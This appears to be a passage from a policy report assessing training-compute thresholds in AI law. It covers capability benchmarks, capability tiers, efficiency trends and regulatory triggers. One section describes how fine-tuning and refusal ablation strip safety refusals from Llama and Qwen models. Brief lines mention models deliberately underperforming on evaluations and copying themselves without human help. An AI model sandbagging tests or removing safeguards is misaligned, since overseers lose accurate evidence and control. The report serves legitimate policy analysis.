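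V4-Pro scored 800, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1260. On a task that V4-Pro has a 50% chance of solving, Opus 4.6 would have a 75% chance and GPT-5.5 about 93%. GPT-5.4 mini scored 749, close enough to V4-Pro's score that the two models may be equally capable.

The choice of tests explains part of the difference between four months and eight. CAISI included two held-out benchmarks, whose tasks developers should not have been able to train on. CAISI built one of them, PortBench, in which a model must rewrite a command-line program in another programming language. The other is the semi-private part of ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, and the mathematics row is an average over three competitions.

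| Benchmark | Held out | V4-Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | No | 96 | 94 | 92 |
| FrontierScience | No | 74 | 72 | 74 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | No | 74 | 79 | 73 |
| PortBench | Yes | 44 | 60 | 41 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Yes | 46 | 63 | No result |

V4-Pro slightly outscored Opus 4.6 in mathematics and science but fell 16 or 17 points behind on the held-out tests. Contamination, where test questions appear in the training data, could produce this pattern. So could tuning the model towards well-known benchmarks without training on their questions. Epoch AI cites evidence that open-weight models do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune more aggressively, and warns that its estimate of the lag may therefore be too short.

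GPT-5.4 mini, a closed American model, also trailed Opus 4.6 by only six points on SWE-Bench Verified but by 19 on PortBench, which suggests that contamination by open-weight developers doesn't explain the whole pattern. PortBench may be better at separating strong models from fairly strong ones, or it may test skills that cheaper models lack.

CAISI gave its five domains equal weight, so ARC-AGI-2 counted as much as all the mathematics benchmarks together. This weighting lowered V4-Pro's rating compared with a simple average over benchmarks.

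Epoch AI's calculation also doesn't include V4-Pro. The two estimates use different rules for deciding when a model has caught up, which accounts for two of the four months between them. Six to eight months therefore summarizes the general lag in early 2026 better than four. On Epoch AI's furniture-assembly benchmark, open-weight models trailed by about seven months.

### Matches in dangerous capabilities

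The same standards are harder to apply to dangerous capabilities because testers rarely include the right comparison models. The table below tallies the main results for open-weight models with estimated compute below 10^25 FLOP. The autonomy and cyber rows count models, and the biology rows count tests.

| Domain | Best of the same date | Best of 6 to 12 months earlier | Some model above 10^25 |
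|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy: METR time horizons | 0 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Cyberattack: CAISI's 2025 tests | 0 of 3 | No comparison | 0 of 5 |
| Biology: DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 2 of 3 | At least 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Biology: Kimi K2.5 | 0 of 3 | No comparison | No comparison |

The results are clearest for autonomy, where they resemble the ECI results. The four models that matched older frontier models are the four most recent releases.

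For cyberattack, the only comparison model with estimated compute above 10^25 FLOP was GPT-5, which is a demanding standard. gpt-oss came closer to matching a frontier model than the table suggests, since it beat Claude Opus 4 on Cybench and was released two days before GPT-5.

R1-0528's two matches in biology were both on multiple-choice tests. The testers left out some of the strongest closed models of the time, so R1-0528 may not have matched the frontier even on these tests.

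More cyber results are available from 2026, but it is undetermined whether the models they cover were trained with more or less than 10^25 FLOP. AISI found that GLM-5.2 lagged frontier models by four to seven months. For GLM-5.3, CAISI found a lag of around four months, while Epoch AI found six to seven.

Epoch AI's estimate comes from a cyber version of the ECI that combines about fifteen benchmarks, mostly of exploit development (*Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*). Open-weight models have tended to trail frontier models by more in exploit development than in short hacking tasks, which may be why this estimate of the lag is longer.

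Lyptus Research tested models on 291 tasks and found that open models lagged the leading ones by about 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The task length that leading models could handle was also doubling every 5.7 months, so the open models could handle tasks about half as long. That length depends heavily on the token budget. GPT-5.3-Codex could handle tasks of 3.1 hours with two million tokens and 10.5 hours with ten million.

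These 2026 studies mostly cover the strongest open-weight model available, so they show how soon the first one catches up with frontier models rather than what share of models do. The tally covers only nine models below 10^25 FLOP, from four developers, and only R1-0528 appears in all three domains. Testers also picked most of the nine because they already looked strong, so the match rate for a typical model below the threshold is probably much lower.

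## How closely do capability tiers follow training compute?

Within a single family of models, larger models consistently have more hazardous knowledge, but the relation between compute and danger is much weaker across developers and years. By 2026, companies were placing small or fast models in tiers they had earlier used for much larger or slower ones. The few tiers that can be compared with a compute estimate show no cut-off at 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP.

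### Size within a family

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) tested Meta's Llama 3 models (1 to 405 billion parameters) and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models (0.5 to 72 billion). It measured their knowledge with WMDP, the multiple-choice test of hazardous subjects. Each model's answer was taken to be the option it gave the highest probability, rather than its written reply, so a refusal couldn't lower the score.

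They measured willingness separately, with 1,111 harmful questions about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks. Another model judged whether each answer complied.

The researchers then removed the models' safeguards in several ways. The simplest was to train each model further on 51 harmful requests paired with helpful answers. The table gives percentages before and after that training.

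| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP chemistry | WMDP cyber | Harmful biology questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-1B | 57 / 57 | 40 / 40 | 36 / 35 | 2 / 58 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 66 / 67 | 46 / 46 | 40 / 39 | 3 / 70 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 73 / 73 | 53 / 55 | 46 / 44 | 0 / 73 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 82 / 82 | 65 / 65 | 57 / 56 | 18 / 78 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 85 / 85 | 73 / 74 | 62 / 62 | 3 / 80 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 51 / 45 | 37 / 32 | 34 / 33 | 74 / 51 |
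| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 67 / 67 | 44 / 46 | 41 / 41 | 75 / 79 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 75 / 75 | 50 / 49 | 53 / 53 | 43 / 98 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 81 / 82 | 61 / 60 | 61 / 60 | 20 / 95 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 84 / 84 | 64 / 65 | 63 / 62 | 21 / 92 |

In both families, every step up in size raised the score on all three knowledge tests. Removing the safeguards hardly changed the scores, except for the smallest Qwen model, which scored lower.

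Llama 3's cyber score did not rise faster across the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that the 8, 70 and 405 billion parameter models were trained with about 7 × 10^23, 6 × 10^24 and 4 × 10^25 FLOP, so the threshold falls between the last two. The score rose by 11 points from 8 to 70 billion parameters, with about nine times the compute, and by five points from 70 to 405 billion, with about six times the compute.

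Scores only partly follow training compute across the two families. Qwen2.5-72B took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP to train, about a fifth as much as Llama 3.1-405B. It scored nine points lower in chemistry, but the two models were level in biology and cyber.

Dombrowski and colleagues multiply a model's knowledge by its compliance and call the product effective dangerous capability. They find that the gap between released models and models stripped of safeguards widens with size. For the Llama models after harmful training, the product for biology rises from 0.33 at 1 billion parameters to 0.68 at 405 billion. Only a little over half of that growth comes from knowledge, and the rest comes from compliance, which the training raised less in the smallest models.

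The same calculation for the Qwen models as released gives the opposite ranking. The product is 0.50 for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 0.18 for the 72-billion-parameter model, because the larger model refuses far more often.

Removing safeguards took little effort at any model size. Training Llama 3.1-405B on 1,000 safe responses raised its compliance on the biology questions from 3% to 77%, although the training wasn't meant to make it harmful. Another method, refusal ablation, requires no training. It finds the direction in a model's internal activations that best separates harmful prompts from harmless ones, then edits the parameters so that the model can no longer use that direction. After refusal ablation, Llama 3.1-8B answered 98% of the harmful biology questions and did about as well as before on harmless trivia. Training the same model to be harmful, by contrast, cut the quality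 of its trivia answers from 93% to 70%, while Llama 3.1-405B lost only five points.

These results cover two families from 2024 with ordinary safeguards, and the Llama models come from three releases rather than one. WMDP measures only knowledge, and Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that their product may overestimate the danger if models are worse at answering harmful questions than the harmless ones in WMDP. The evidence is good enough to rank models within these families, but not to show at what size a model becomes able to help someone do serious harm.

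### What the tiers mean

Companies make that judgement when they assign a model to a capability tier. The table summarises the main definitions. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the wording for cyberattack. The CB-1 and CB-2 definitions come from Anthropic.

| Developer | Tier | What the model can do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High, biology | Give novices meaningful help in creating known threats |
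| OpenAI | High, cyber | Remove bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating them end to end against reasonably hardened targets |
| OpenAI | Critical, cyber | Build working exploits for unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help |
| Anthropic | CB-1 | Meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon |
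| Anthropic | CB-2 | Replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon |
| Google DeepMind | Cyber threshold | Help enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale |

None of these definitions refers to training compute. OpenAI's cyber tiers depend on what the model can do, while Google DeepMind's threshold depends on how much extra harm would result. Anterola and colleagues point out that a model could therefore reach OpenAI's High tier without triggering Google DeepMind's threshold. Anthropic has had no cyber threshold since it rewrote its policy in February 2026, though it still runs cyber tests.

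A developer assigns a tier by testing the model and weighing the results, usually without publishing a pass mark. It can also use other models' results to judge the tier. Anthropic (2026) used only automated tests to check Claude Haiku 5.5, its newest small model, for dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, because the model wasn't at the frontier. On four tests related to the CB-1 tier, Haiku at least matched Claude Sonnet 5 but fell short of Claude Opus 5, and Anthropic treated it as CB-1. Anthropic ruled out CB-2 partly because stronger models had not reached that tier.

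This shortcut is sensible, but any mistake about the stronger model carries over to the weaker one. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination* notes that Anthropic's CB-2 decision on Claude Mythos 5.1 relied heavily on tests with human participants or experts. Anthropic held that judgement "with some uncertainty".

A developer may assign a model to a higher tier as a precaution. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 reports biological tests that included uplift trials, expert red-teaming and attempts to get round DNA screening. Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 needed the protections it calls ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), so it applied them. It released Sonnet 4 under the weaker ASL-2 standard. Both levels are sets of safeguards, so a model's level reflects Anthropic's caution as well as the test results.

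In 2026, Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that Claude Sonnet 5 could give only limited help to people who could not make chemical or biological weapons on their own. It still deployed the model with the same chemical and biological protections as the more capable Opus 5.

### Tiers beside compute estimates

The next table lists the tiers with Epoch AI's estimates of training compute. The estimate for gpt-oss-120b is firm, the other three are speculative, and there are none for the closed models of 2026.

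| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10^24 | Below High in biology and cyber |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | 5.0 × 10^25 | ASL-2 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | High in biology |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 1.5 × 10^26 | ASL-3 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | March 2026 | No estimate | High in cyber |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | May 2026 | No estimate | High in biology and cyber |
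| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | September 2026 | No estimate | CB-1 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | October 2026 | No estimate | CB-1 |

Among the four models with compute estimates, the two in higher tiers are the two trained with the most compute. This is weak evidence of a relation, because the same pattern would occur by chance one time in six if tiers were unrelated to compute.

The apparent dividing line falls between Sonnet 4 and GPT-5, whose training-compute estimates differ by only a third, and it also matches neither legal threshold. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP would have covered Sonnet 4, which Anthropic left in the lower tier, and a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would have missed GPT-5.

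The speculative compute estimates could easily be in the wrong order. Epoch AI thinks Opus 4 probably took between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train, a range that includes its estimate for GPT-5. It got the Claude 4 figures by scaling up its estimate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which it had inferred from benchmark scores, so those figures aren't independent evidence that compute predicts capability.

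The name GPT-5 also covers several models, so one compute estimate can't apply to all of them. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* distinguishes a fast model from a thinking model and describes smaller versions, down to one called nano.

Models from 2026 provide better evidence that models other than the largest can reach high tiers. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes the company's first general-purpose model with safeguards for High cyber capability. Two months later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) was the first to apply the High tier in both cyber and biology to one of the company's quick-response models. OpenAI doesn't disclose whether the Instant model took less compute to train.

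Haiku 5.5 is the clearest case, because Anthropic describes it as small. In May 2025, Anthropic applied ASL-3 to Opus 4 but not to the mid-sized Sonnet 4. Seventeen months later, its small model was in CB-1, the tier for which Anthropic uses ASL-3 protections on Opus 5.5. Haiku 5.5 beat Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 on part of one test, which involved predicting the properties of RNA sequences, but it struggled to design new sequences from its predictions. It may still have taken more compute to train than Opus 4, since a small model can be trained on a lot of data.

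### More efficient training

Capability tiers follow training compute less closely over time, mainly because developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less compute. Published estimates of this reduction range from about 3-fold to 60-fold per year.

The low estimates mostly concern pre-training. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three of them, all between about threefold and fourfold a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of twofold to sixfold a year, citing a 2024 study.

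The high estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. It covers models from 2023 to 2025 and includes training after pre-training. For each level of capability, the author found the models that reached it with less compute than any before them, then fitted a line to show how fast the requirement fell. Averaging the slopes with weights the author chose gives a 60-fold fall per year, while the median slope gives a 16-fold fall.

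An inefficient early model can exaggerate the estimated rate of progress, because almost any later model will look much more efficient. Participants in the discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* raised this concern about xAI's Grok models. One reply was that several capability levels without such models still show gains of 16 to 26 times a year. The MIRI author expects a gain of about 20 times over the following year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200 times.

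The method also needs more data than exists. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) reports reductions of 2-fold to 400-fold per year from a similar method, with a median of about 10-fold, but describes the method as quite unreliable.

Estimates of how quickly training efficiency improves depend heavily on uncertain compute figures. In METR's autonomy tests, Kimi K2 Thinking matched Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon nine months later, with an estimated 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute against 3.3 × 10^25. At that rate, the compute needed for the same result falls by a factor of about 16 a year. But Epoch AI's range for Claude 3.7 Sonnet runs from 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP, so the factor could be anywhere from 4 to 70, which covers nearly the whole range of published estimates.

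The estimates may also disagree because the efficiency gain varies with scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared old and new designs by training models with each. The Transformer, the design behind modern language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as its predecessor at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Extrapolated to 10^23 FLOP, the experiments imply a gain of about 2.2 times a year, most of it from two changes that help large runs more than small ones. If that is right, some of the progress that appears to come from new inventions comes from building bigger models. However, the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP and left out improvements in data.

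Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an opinion piece, attributes much of the gain in training efficiency to better data. Its author guesses that efficiency across all training improves about 10 times a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, and warns that no estimate fully captures training after pre-training. Estimates that include this later training are more relevant to compute thresholds, because it contributes to what a model can do, but they are also less certain.

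### Reasoning, distillation and compute at the time of use

Reinforcement learning for reasoning can change a model's capability tier without much change in its size. It probably accounts for most of R1-0528's 29-point lead on ProtocolQA over DeepSeek-V3-0324, which is the same size. Rivals can also copy the technique with less compute. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that DeepSeek's original R1, released months after OpenAI's o1, took 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, compared with a speculative 4 × 10^25 for o1.

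Distillation trains a weaker model on a stronger model's answers, which saves compute by reusing work the stronger model has already done. DeepSeek used R1 to train several Qwen2.5 models this way. Their results on AIME, a mathematics competition, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, show both the benefit and the limits of distillation.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | GPQA |
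|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen-32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen-7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% |

About 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1. For the 32-billion-parameter model, that would take

6 × (32 × 10^9) × (4 × 10^9) ≈ 7.7 × 10^20 FLOP

on top of the base model's own training. This is about 5,000 times less than the estimate for R1. Under the European guidelines, the developer wouldn't have to count R1's training compute either.

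Distillation works less well across a broad range of abilities than on a few benchmarks. Epoch AI guesses that distillation can reduce the compute needed to come close to a frontier model by a factor of several, but probably not by a factor of ten. A developer that wants strong reasoning across many settings would still need to do its own large-scale reinforcement learning.

Distillation also passes on only what the stronger model will produce. The Decoder reports that US science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot AI of training Kimi K3 on outputs from Anthropic's Claude Fable. If the accusation is true, Anthropic's filters could help explain Kimi K3's weak exploit scores. A distilled model may then be less dangerous than its general scores suggest, at least until its developer trains it on hazardous tasks.

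A trained model's capabilities depend partly on how much compute it uses when it runs. In Lyptus Research's tests, a fivefold increase in the token budget let GPT-5.3-Codex handle cyber tasks that were more than three times as long.

Even a generous budget is tiny beside a training run. Generating or reading a token takes about two operations per active parameter. When Kimi K3, with 104 billion active parameters, attacked the simulated company network, it could use up to 100 million tokens per attempt:

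2 × (104 × 10^9) × (100 × 10^6) ≈ 2 × 10^19 FLOP

Someone could make nearly half a million such attempts with 10^25 FLOP. The calculation leaves out the compute needed to compare tokens with one another, but it also counts tokens that the software could reuse from earlier steps with little compute.

### How a fixed threshold ages

OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, took about as much compute to train as GPT-3, from 2020. A compute threshold would treat the two models alike, even though gpt-oss-20b does substantially better on a standard test of general knowledge, as Epoch AI points out.

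The same reasoning can be applied to the figure of 10^26, which entered American policy in October 2023. If efficiency improves by a factor g each year, the compute needed after t years to match a run of size C is

C(t) = C / g^t

For a 10^26 run with the methods of October 2023, the compute needed three years later would be:

| Efficiency gain per year | Compute needed in October 2026 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
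| 3 times | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| 10 times | 1.0 × 10^23 |
| 60 times | 4.6 × 10^20 |

The last row is hardly credible. It would mean that a model with 1 billion parameters and 77 billion training tokens could match one trained with nearly five times GPT-4's compute. A 60-fold annual gain may have occurred on particular benchmarks over short periods, but it can't have held for capability in general over three years.

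Even the slowest rate in the table is enough to bring the compute needed for that capability below the European and American thresholds. The largest training runs have grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, or about 125-fold over three years. More of the largest models therefore cross a fixed threshold each year, while developers need less and less compute to reach the capability that the threshold originally marked.

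## What do these results show about compute thresholds as a legal trigger?

The argument against compute thresholds is that they fail to serve their purpose, because the law exempts models trained below them and some of those models have abilities that worry regulators.

There is fairly good evidence that some models trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in California and New York, have dangerous capabilities. The evidence is more mixed below the European threshold of 10^25. Models below the European threshold are also not fully exempt, because the European Commission can still designate them as having systemic risk. And dangerous models below a threshold show that it has failed only if it was supposed to catch every dangerous model by itself, which the main defenders of compute thresholds deny.

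### Hooker's critique and the ways around a threshold

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, concluded that compute thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is changing quickly, and that researchers are bad at predicting which abilities will appear at which scale. If so, nobody can know where to set a threshold. She also pointed out that neither the American executive order nor the EU AI Act justified the threshold it chose.

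One of her examples is Aya 23 8B, which easily outperformed BLOOM 176B with 4.5% of the parameters. More recently, DeepSeek-R1-0528 also beat a larger model, Llama 3.1-405B, on both biology troubleshooting tests with about a tenth of the estimated compute. Both comparisons set a newer model against an older one, so they show that a fixed threshold goes out of date, but not that compute is uninformative about models released at the same time. None of the 19 recent open-weight models below 10^25 FLOP in Epoch AI's data matched the best model available at its release.

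When Hooker wrote the essay, she headed Cohere For AI, the research arm of Cohere, which develops language models. Cohere's policy primer, *The Limits of Thresholds*, draws on her work. The company has a commercial interest in where regulators set compute thresholds, though this doesn't affect the benchmark results she cites.

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) describes four ways in which a capable model can stay below a threshold. A developer can train an existing model further, use one model to help train another, enlarge a trained model instead of starting again, or let a model use more compute when it answers. The paper suggests that regulators adjust reported training compute upward to account for these methods. For a model that reuses another, the adjustment would be up to tenfold, so regulators might treat a reported 2 × 10^24 FLOP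 as 2 × 10^25.

The largest saving in training compute comes from using more compute when the model is run, which none of the thresholds counts. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that raising this compute 100 to 1,000 times above the most efficient level can usually replace about 99% of a model's training compute. They warn that their figures come from experiments designed for other purposes. The extra compute is also needed again each time someone uses the model.

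A developer with few chips has good reason to use all four techniques even if it isn't trying to avoid regulation. Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* notes that the Act also allows regulators to classify a model by its benchmark results, so a developer that did want to avoid European duties might not succeed.

### The threshold as a first filter

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, agree with Hooker that compute is a very crude proxy for risk. More compute tends to reduce a model's prediction errors, fewer errors tend to mean more capability, and more capability tends to mean more risk, but each of these links is loose. They therefore argue that a threshold should only select models for closer inspection, and that evaluations of those models should determine which safeguards the developer needs. They compare this to American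 environmental regulation, in which officials first check whether a contaminant's concentration exceeds a set level and carry out a full risk assessment only if it does.

Compute suits the role of legal trigger because a developer can estimate it before training, and a cloud provider can help verify it without seeing the model. Training also costs more as compute rises. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting chips for a final training run costs about $7 million at 10^25 FLOP and $70 million at 10^26, which means few small companies or universities would have to comply.

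A compute threshold can miss a dangerous model or catch a harmless one. The second error matters little if the resulting duty is light. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) makes this argument for registration, and adds that compute and cost may be the only workable proxies until government agencies can evaluate models well. CAISI and the UK's AISI can now do so, but only for a few models at a time.

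Heim and Koessler also argue that stricter duties call for a higher threshold, all else being equal. The EU, however, has stricter duties than the American states and a lower threshold. By Heim and Koessler's reasoning, the states could justify a lower threshold than the EU's.

Heim and Koessler recommended that regulators count only pre-training compute, partly because later training usually took about 1% as much compute and, except for one small robotics model, at most about 14%. That recommendation is now harder to justify, because whether DeepSeek V4-Pro's total exceeds 10^25 FLOP may depend on its later training.

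### Applying both kinds of error

The table lists the clearest candidates for each kind of error. The compute estimates for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 are speculative, and o4-mini's training compute is only probably below 10^25 FLOP.

| Threshold | Possible misses | Possible needless catches |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | Kimi K2.5, o4-mini | Llama 3.1-405B, Claude Sonnet 4 |
| 10^26 | GPT-5, Kimi K3 | No clear case |

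If the estimate of its training compute is right, GPT-5 is the most serious case that the 10^26 FLOP threshold misses, because OpenAI placed the model in its High tier for biology. Kimi K3 is very probably below the threshold too, and it completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten runs. California and New York have no power to bring either model under their rules by designating it.

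Whether the European threshold has missed any models depends on its purpose. The Act targets models that match the most advanced ones, and by that standard the 19 recent open-weight models are not misses. o4-mini might be one, since its general score was within half a point of the leading model's. If the aim is to catch models that could help someone cause severe harm, Kimi K2.5 is a plausible miss because of its strong results in computational biology, but nobody has shown that it makes an attacker more likely to succeed. OpenAI judged gpt-oss-120b, also below 10^25 FLOP, to be below its High capability level even after training it for harmful use.

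In hindsight, the compute threshold seems to have caught Llama 3.1-405B needlessly, since the model did poorly in biology troubleshooting and practical tasks. But regulators could not have known this before someone tested it, and a first filter is meant to prompt that testing. Similarly, Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4 and then released it under the company's weaker safeguards.

Too few models have published compute estimates above 10^26 FLOP to judge how often that threshold covers models needlessly. One of them, Claude Opus 4, received Anthropic's stronger protections. These examples also can't be used to estimate an error rate for either threshold, because testers mostly chose models that already looked strong.

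Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defends thresholds by arguing that new dangers will probably appear first in the models trained with the most compute. Open-weight models below 10^25 FLOP have followed the frontier, as this argument predicts. Above that level, compute is a less reliable guide to how models rank, since GPT-5 scored slightly higher than Grok 4 despite using an estimated 13% as much compute.

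### Lowering or moving the threshold

A European threshold of 10^24 FLOP would have covered all 19 of the recent open-weight models, but not the smaller version of Evo 2, one of the two models researchers used to design working bacteriophages.

The difficulty with a lower threshold is that it would cover many more models. In mid-2025, Epoch AI listed 33 models that it estimated at 10^25 FLOP or more. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counts at least 324 that were probably above 10^23, so the number above 10^24 was between the two. CAISI completed its assessment of GLM-5.2 in 22 days. At that rate, a single team would need almost 20 years to assess 324 models. Developers would do most of the testing, but regulators would still have to read and question the results.

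The number of models above the thresholds will grow even if the thresholds stay the same. Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030, and its scenarios for 2030 range from about 60 to 500. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 81 models above 10^26 FLOP and 165 above 10^25 by the end of 2028. Epoch AI counts DeepSeek-V3 and R1 as one model because R1 is a further-trained version of V3. A law that counted such versions separately would cover more models.

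Heim and Koessler point out that improving efficiency gives regulators reasons both to lower a compute threshold and to raise it. The same capability takes less compute each year, which favours a lower threshold, but more developers can also reach any given threshold, which favours a higher one.

Hooker proposes a threshold that adjusts automatically to a percentile of the models released each year, combined with an index of several measures. This would keep the number of regulated models manageable. But a threshold tied to the largest training runs rises as those runs grow, while the compute needed for a given dangerous ability falls. If regulators had set the threshold in mid-2025 at a tenth of the largest known run, it would have been 5 × 10^25 FLOP, based on the estimated training compute of Grok 4. That is five times the current European threshold, and every model between the two would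 no longer have been covered.

### Puri's low-compute study

*Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) gives a different reason to doubt that regulators can solve the problem by restricting smaller amounts of compute. Puri, a researcher at RAND, studied disinformation, targeted phishing, voice-cloning fraud and deepfakes. He based each simulated campaign on a real case, broke it into tasks such as writing posts or generating audio, and measured how much compute models with fewer than 30 billion parameters used for those tasks on a data-centre chip. Nearly all the campaigns could run on consumer hardware. Ten older chips, together costing thousands of dollars second-hand, would provide more compute than even his upper estimates.

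He then measured the compute used for ordinary work, including predicting protein structures, transcribing calls to a call centre and training a recommendation system. Each took more compute than any of the harmful campaigns. The compute for one biomedical experiment could have produced hundreds of millions of pieces of synthetic content. A limit low enough to stop the campaigns would therefore also stop a lot of legitimate research and business.

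Puri examines fraud and disinformation, not mass-casualty weapons. Someone planning a biological attack may need a much more capable model, and a higher threshold might catch that model without affecting call centres. Puri also measured the compute needed to run models, whereas the legal thresholds count the compute used to train them. But small models also take little compute to train. A model with 7 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens takes about 8 × 10^22 FLOP, so a training threshold that covered such models would be over 100 times lower than Europe's. Puri acknowledges that nobody has fully proved that models of this size could carry out the campaigns successfully.

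### Triggers other than compute

A law could instead apply to models based on what they can do, who made them or how many people use them. Each of these triggers would cover a different set of the models tested so far.

| Trigger | Would probably catch | Would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | GLM-5.3, Kimi K3, Kimi K2.5 | Models that nobody tests |
| Developer's revenue | o4-mini, gpt-oss, Code World Model | Evo 2 and most university tools |
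| Number of users | GPT-5, gpt-oss | Any model on its release day |

Capability is the most relevant of the three. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls it a better proxy for risk than compute, and easier to evaluate than risk itself. But which models a capability trigger catches depends heavily on the choice of test. A trigger based on the human score for hazardous biology questions would have caught all 18 models that Shanghai AI Laboratory tested, while one based on the laboratory's troubleshooting line would have caught none.

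A capability trigger also depends on developers running the tests and reporting the results, which Z.ai did not do for GLM-5.2's cyber capability. Heim and Koessler add that a developer could choose favourable tests or build a model that deliberately does badly on them. They recommend assessing capability as a second stage, after compute. Given how much open-weight models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP can now do, combining the two measures would fit the evidence better than using either alone. A low compute threshold would trigger notification and a few cheap tests, and models that did well on those would then get a full evaluation.

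A revenue trigger like California's $500 million threshold is simple to check, but it would cover every harmless small model that OpenAI, Google, Meta or Alibaba releases. Moonshot and Z.ai could move in or out of its scope as their sales changed, even if their models stayed the same. A revenue trigger would also miss most specialised biological tools, which mainly come from universities.

User numbers are more useful for harms that grow with use, such as biased answers, than for a biological attack, which may need only one user. Regulators can't count users before release, and nobody knows how many people run a downloaded model. Under the EU AI Act's criteria for designation, a model with at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU is presumed to have a high impact on the market.

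The Commission can designate models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, which could answer the criticism that the threshold misses dangerous models. As of October 2026, it does not appear to have used this power. Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, would be an obvious candidate for review.

### Whether the delay gives defenders enough time

A threshold that exempts models behind the frontier may still provide warning of what those models will soon be able to do. Open-weight models have recently trailed leading closed models by roughly four to nine months in most comparisons. Defenders can use evaluations of the leading models to learn what to prepare for.

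How much a delay of a few months helps depends on the danger. A software company can use the newest closed model to find and fix flaws before an open-weight model can exploit them. Biological defences tend to take longer. Puri notes that designing a biological weapon with AI might be much easier than making and distributing a vaccine, even if the defenders have far more compute. A few months could therefore be valuable in cybersecurity but inadequate in biology. This is a judgement about how defenders work, which the test results can't confirm or refute.

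A delay also ends permanently when a developer releases the weights. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) considers the release of a catastrophically dangerous model almost impossible to reverse. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few chips can run it, and the weights of the leading open models fit in about a terabyte. After such a release, governments would have to monitor even small groups of chips. Barnett, who works at MIRI, is writing about how governments could preserve the option to halt AI development, and he doesn't regard existing systems as catastrophically dangerous. His argument supports testing models before release more than it supports withholding the open-weight models available now.

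Open weights also have large benefits. Outsiders can test the models without the developer's help and retrain them to study safeguards. Users can keep private data on their own machines, and defenders can search for software flaws cheaply.

Some people whose main fear is that humans will lose control of advanced AI would accept considerable risk for these benefits. Suppose that releasing a model raised the annual chance of a pandemic that kills 30 million people by 0.1 percentage points. That would add 30,000 expected deaths a year, far more than ordinary commercial benefits could easily justify. The argument for accepting this risk is that open models help outside researchers make AI safer and show the public what AI can do, which might reduce the chance of an even larger catastrophe. This requires confidence in a benefit that is very hard to measure. The benefit would also be smaller if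 companies gave researchers better access to closed models, or if most safety research needed only small open ones.

Even on this view, open release becomes too dangerous at some level of capability. A model probably reaches that level when it can greatly accelerate AI research, survive and copy itself without human help, or speed up the development of new biological weapons. The open-weight models of 2026 may be closer to that level than earlier ones, but there is little published evidence on how well they act on their own.
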